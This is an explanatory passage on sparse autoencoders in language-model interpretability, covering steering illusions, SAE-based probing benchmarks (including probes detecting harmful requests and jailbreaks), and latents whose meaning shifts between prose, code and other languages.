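Suppose an SAE has a single latent for "blue square" in the network that handles colour and shape separately. Strengthening that latent adds some blue and some square, so the network's output becomes more like that for a blue square. The steering succeeds although the network has no "blue square" unit. A direction that only partly overlaps with one the network uses can also have much the same effect if the researcher increases it enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that latents close to the direction found by a trained classifier tend to steer about equally well, so a successful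 intervention doesn't single out one of them. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, even latents that had to stay close to random directions worked as well as fully trained ones for editing facts.

An intervention can also activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose that an activation contains two numbers, a and b:

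- The number a is +1 for questions and −1 for statements, but later layers ignore it.
- The number b is 0 for both, but later layers would respond if it changed.

The network ignores a, and b is always 0 in normal use, so the network must recognise questions without relying on a or b. An experiment can still wrongly suggest that it uses the diagonal direction, in which a and b increase together. Questions and statements have different values along this direction, so it seems to represent the difference between them. If a researcher gives a statement the value that a question has along the diagonal, (a, b) changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output then changes, but only because b is no longer 0.

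Removing the diagonal part instead of replacing it doesn't avoid the illusion, because removal changes b to 0.5. The researcher could discover the problem by testing a and b separately, since changing a alone has no effect and b alone does not distinguish questions from statements. In a real network, it is much harder to know how to split a direction into such parts.

Strong steering may also produce activations unlike any that the network produces by itself. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the highest activity of any latent on the prompt. An experiment at normal strength is therefore better evidence that the network uses the feature. The component claim needs further evidence, such as that the direction works better than its neighbours and that SAEs with different starting weights also find it.

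### Do latents help to detect known concepts?

If SAEs divide activations into the network's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few latents should learn a concept from little data and ignore irrelevant details. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or names of basketball players, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

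For each task, the study trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the original activations. To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a user who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. It then measured whether adding SAE probes to the user's options improved the result on new data.

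With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few, when one class was much rarer or when some labels were wrong, which are the conditions where a good set of concepts should have helped most.

In eight further tests, the new texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight automatically selected latents, including an irrelevant one labelled as concerning materials for scientific experiments. A probe that used only the latent for living rooms generalised better. Readable labels helped to identify the irrelevant latent.

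At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests with *jailbreaks*, additions meant to get around the model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. No single SAE latent could separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

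They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use any direction, but it too did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the relevant information, so choosing better latents could not have solved the whole problem.

Smith and colleagues point out that these results have more than one explanation. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the lack of a latent for it may not be an error in the SAE. Or the model may represent it as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. A linear probe can succeed in either case because it can combine many directions.

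Probe performance therefore can't show either that the latents are meaningless or that they are true components. But the results weaken the practical argument that SAEs are so useful that they must have found the network's concepts. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative. Smith and colleagues cited their own results and similar ones from other groups as reasons to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

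### A latent that means islands in prose and indentation in code

The tests of probes on unfamiliar data raise a more basic question about labels, because researchers usually base a label on one collection of text and the latent may respond to something else in another.

Dorrell's condition, which rules out a feature that is active only when another one is, is a partial test of this. The SAE trained on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 small met the condition on the kind of web text it was trained on. Dorrell also tested it on other samples of about 65,000 tokens, using only latents active on at least 325 of those tokens. It met the condition on another collection of web pages and on English Wikipedia, but did not on code or on French and German Wikipedia.

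In one pair of latents from Python code, the first is active on the spaces that indent lines, and the second is active only on some of these spaces, inside more deeply nested code. On code, the second looks like a detector of nested indentation. On web text, it is active on mentions of islands and beaches, such as the name "Sapelo Island", while the first is active on stray spaces, and the two are never active together.

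A researcher who saw only web text would label the second latent "islands and beaches". The label would accurately describe its activity there and could score well on new web text, but it would be wrong for code, so someone who used the latent to find texts about islands would also get a lot of Python code.

The finding has at least two possible explanations. GPT-2 may use overlapping directions for islands and indentation because it rarely has to represent both at once. Or code may produce unusual activations that happen to exceed the latent's threshold, even though the part of the activation that the latent detects has no role in processing indentation. The optimality test can't distinguish between these explanations, but steering the latent on code and on prose could help.

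The French and German failures are different. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". Others respond to English grammatical words such as "as" and "like". On web text, these grammatical-word latents are almost always active without the foreign-word latent. One of them was active on 2,129 tokens, and the foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of these. On French text, the foreign-word latent responds to almost every word, so it is active whenever a grammatical-word latent is. The label "foreign words" still makes sense, but it no longer distinguishes one part of the text from another.

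Failing the test shows that the dictionary is no longer optimal for the data, but not that a label has become false. French and German also passed a stricter test on groups of up to 100 latents, though by a smaller margin than English. On code, 2 of the 25 latents tested this way failed.

Dorrell also applied the same SAE to GPT-2's activations at other layers on ordinary web text. Twenty-two pairs failed at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none failed at layers 7 and 9. The test can thus warn, with little computation, that an SAE doesn't suit the activations it is applied to. Passing is weaker evidence that it does, because the test is lenient.

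### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern only the use of SAEs to detect or produce a concept the researcher already knows, as in probing and steering. Other methods do this well. A probe can learn the concept from labelled examples, and a language model can follow an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. SAE activities also contain no more information than the activations the SAE computes them from.

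These alternatives are harder to use when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, because they need the concept as a starting point. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a study that searched such lists for concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline, or which party a speech in Congress comes from. Another study looked for the concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

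These two examples need different evidence. In the study of headlines, the latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Researchers can then have people or another model label new headlines for surprise, and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. The hypothesis can be right even if the latent is not a component of the network that supplied the activations, and a bad latent wastes only the time spent testing it. In the study of the poem, the conclusion is about the model itself, so the researchers have to show by intervention that the concept affects the next line.

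Other methods can also discover such things. Smith and colleagues found SAE probes helpful for cleaning their data, because they could quickly see from the latents that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They think they might have found this without an SAE, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect similar problems. Smith and colleagues still planned to use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. Peng and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for known concepts either, and cite Arad and colleagues' results as a sign of progress there.

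A list of candidates is also incomplete, because SAEs can miss rare features and can leave out a property that the network uses when a slightly stronger one hides it. An auditor who finds a latent for a harmful bias can test it, but can't conclude from finding none that the model is free of that bias.
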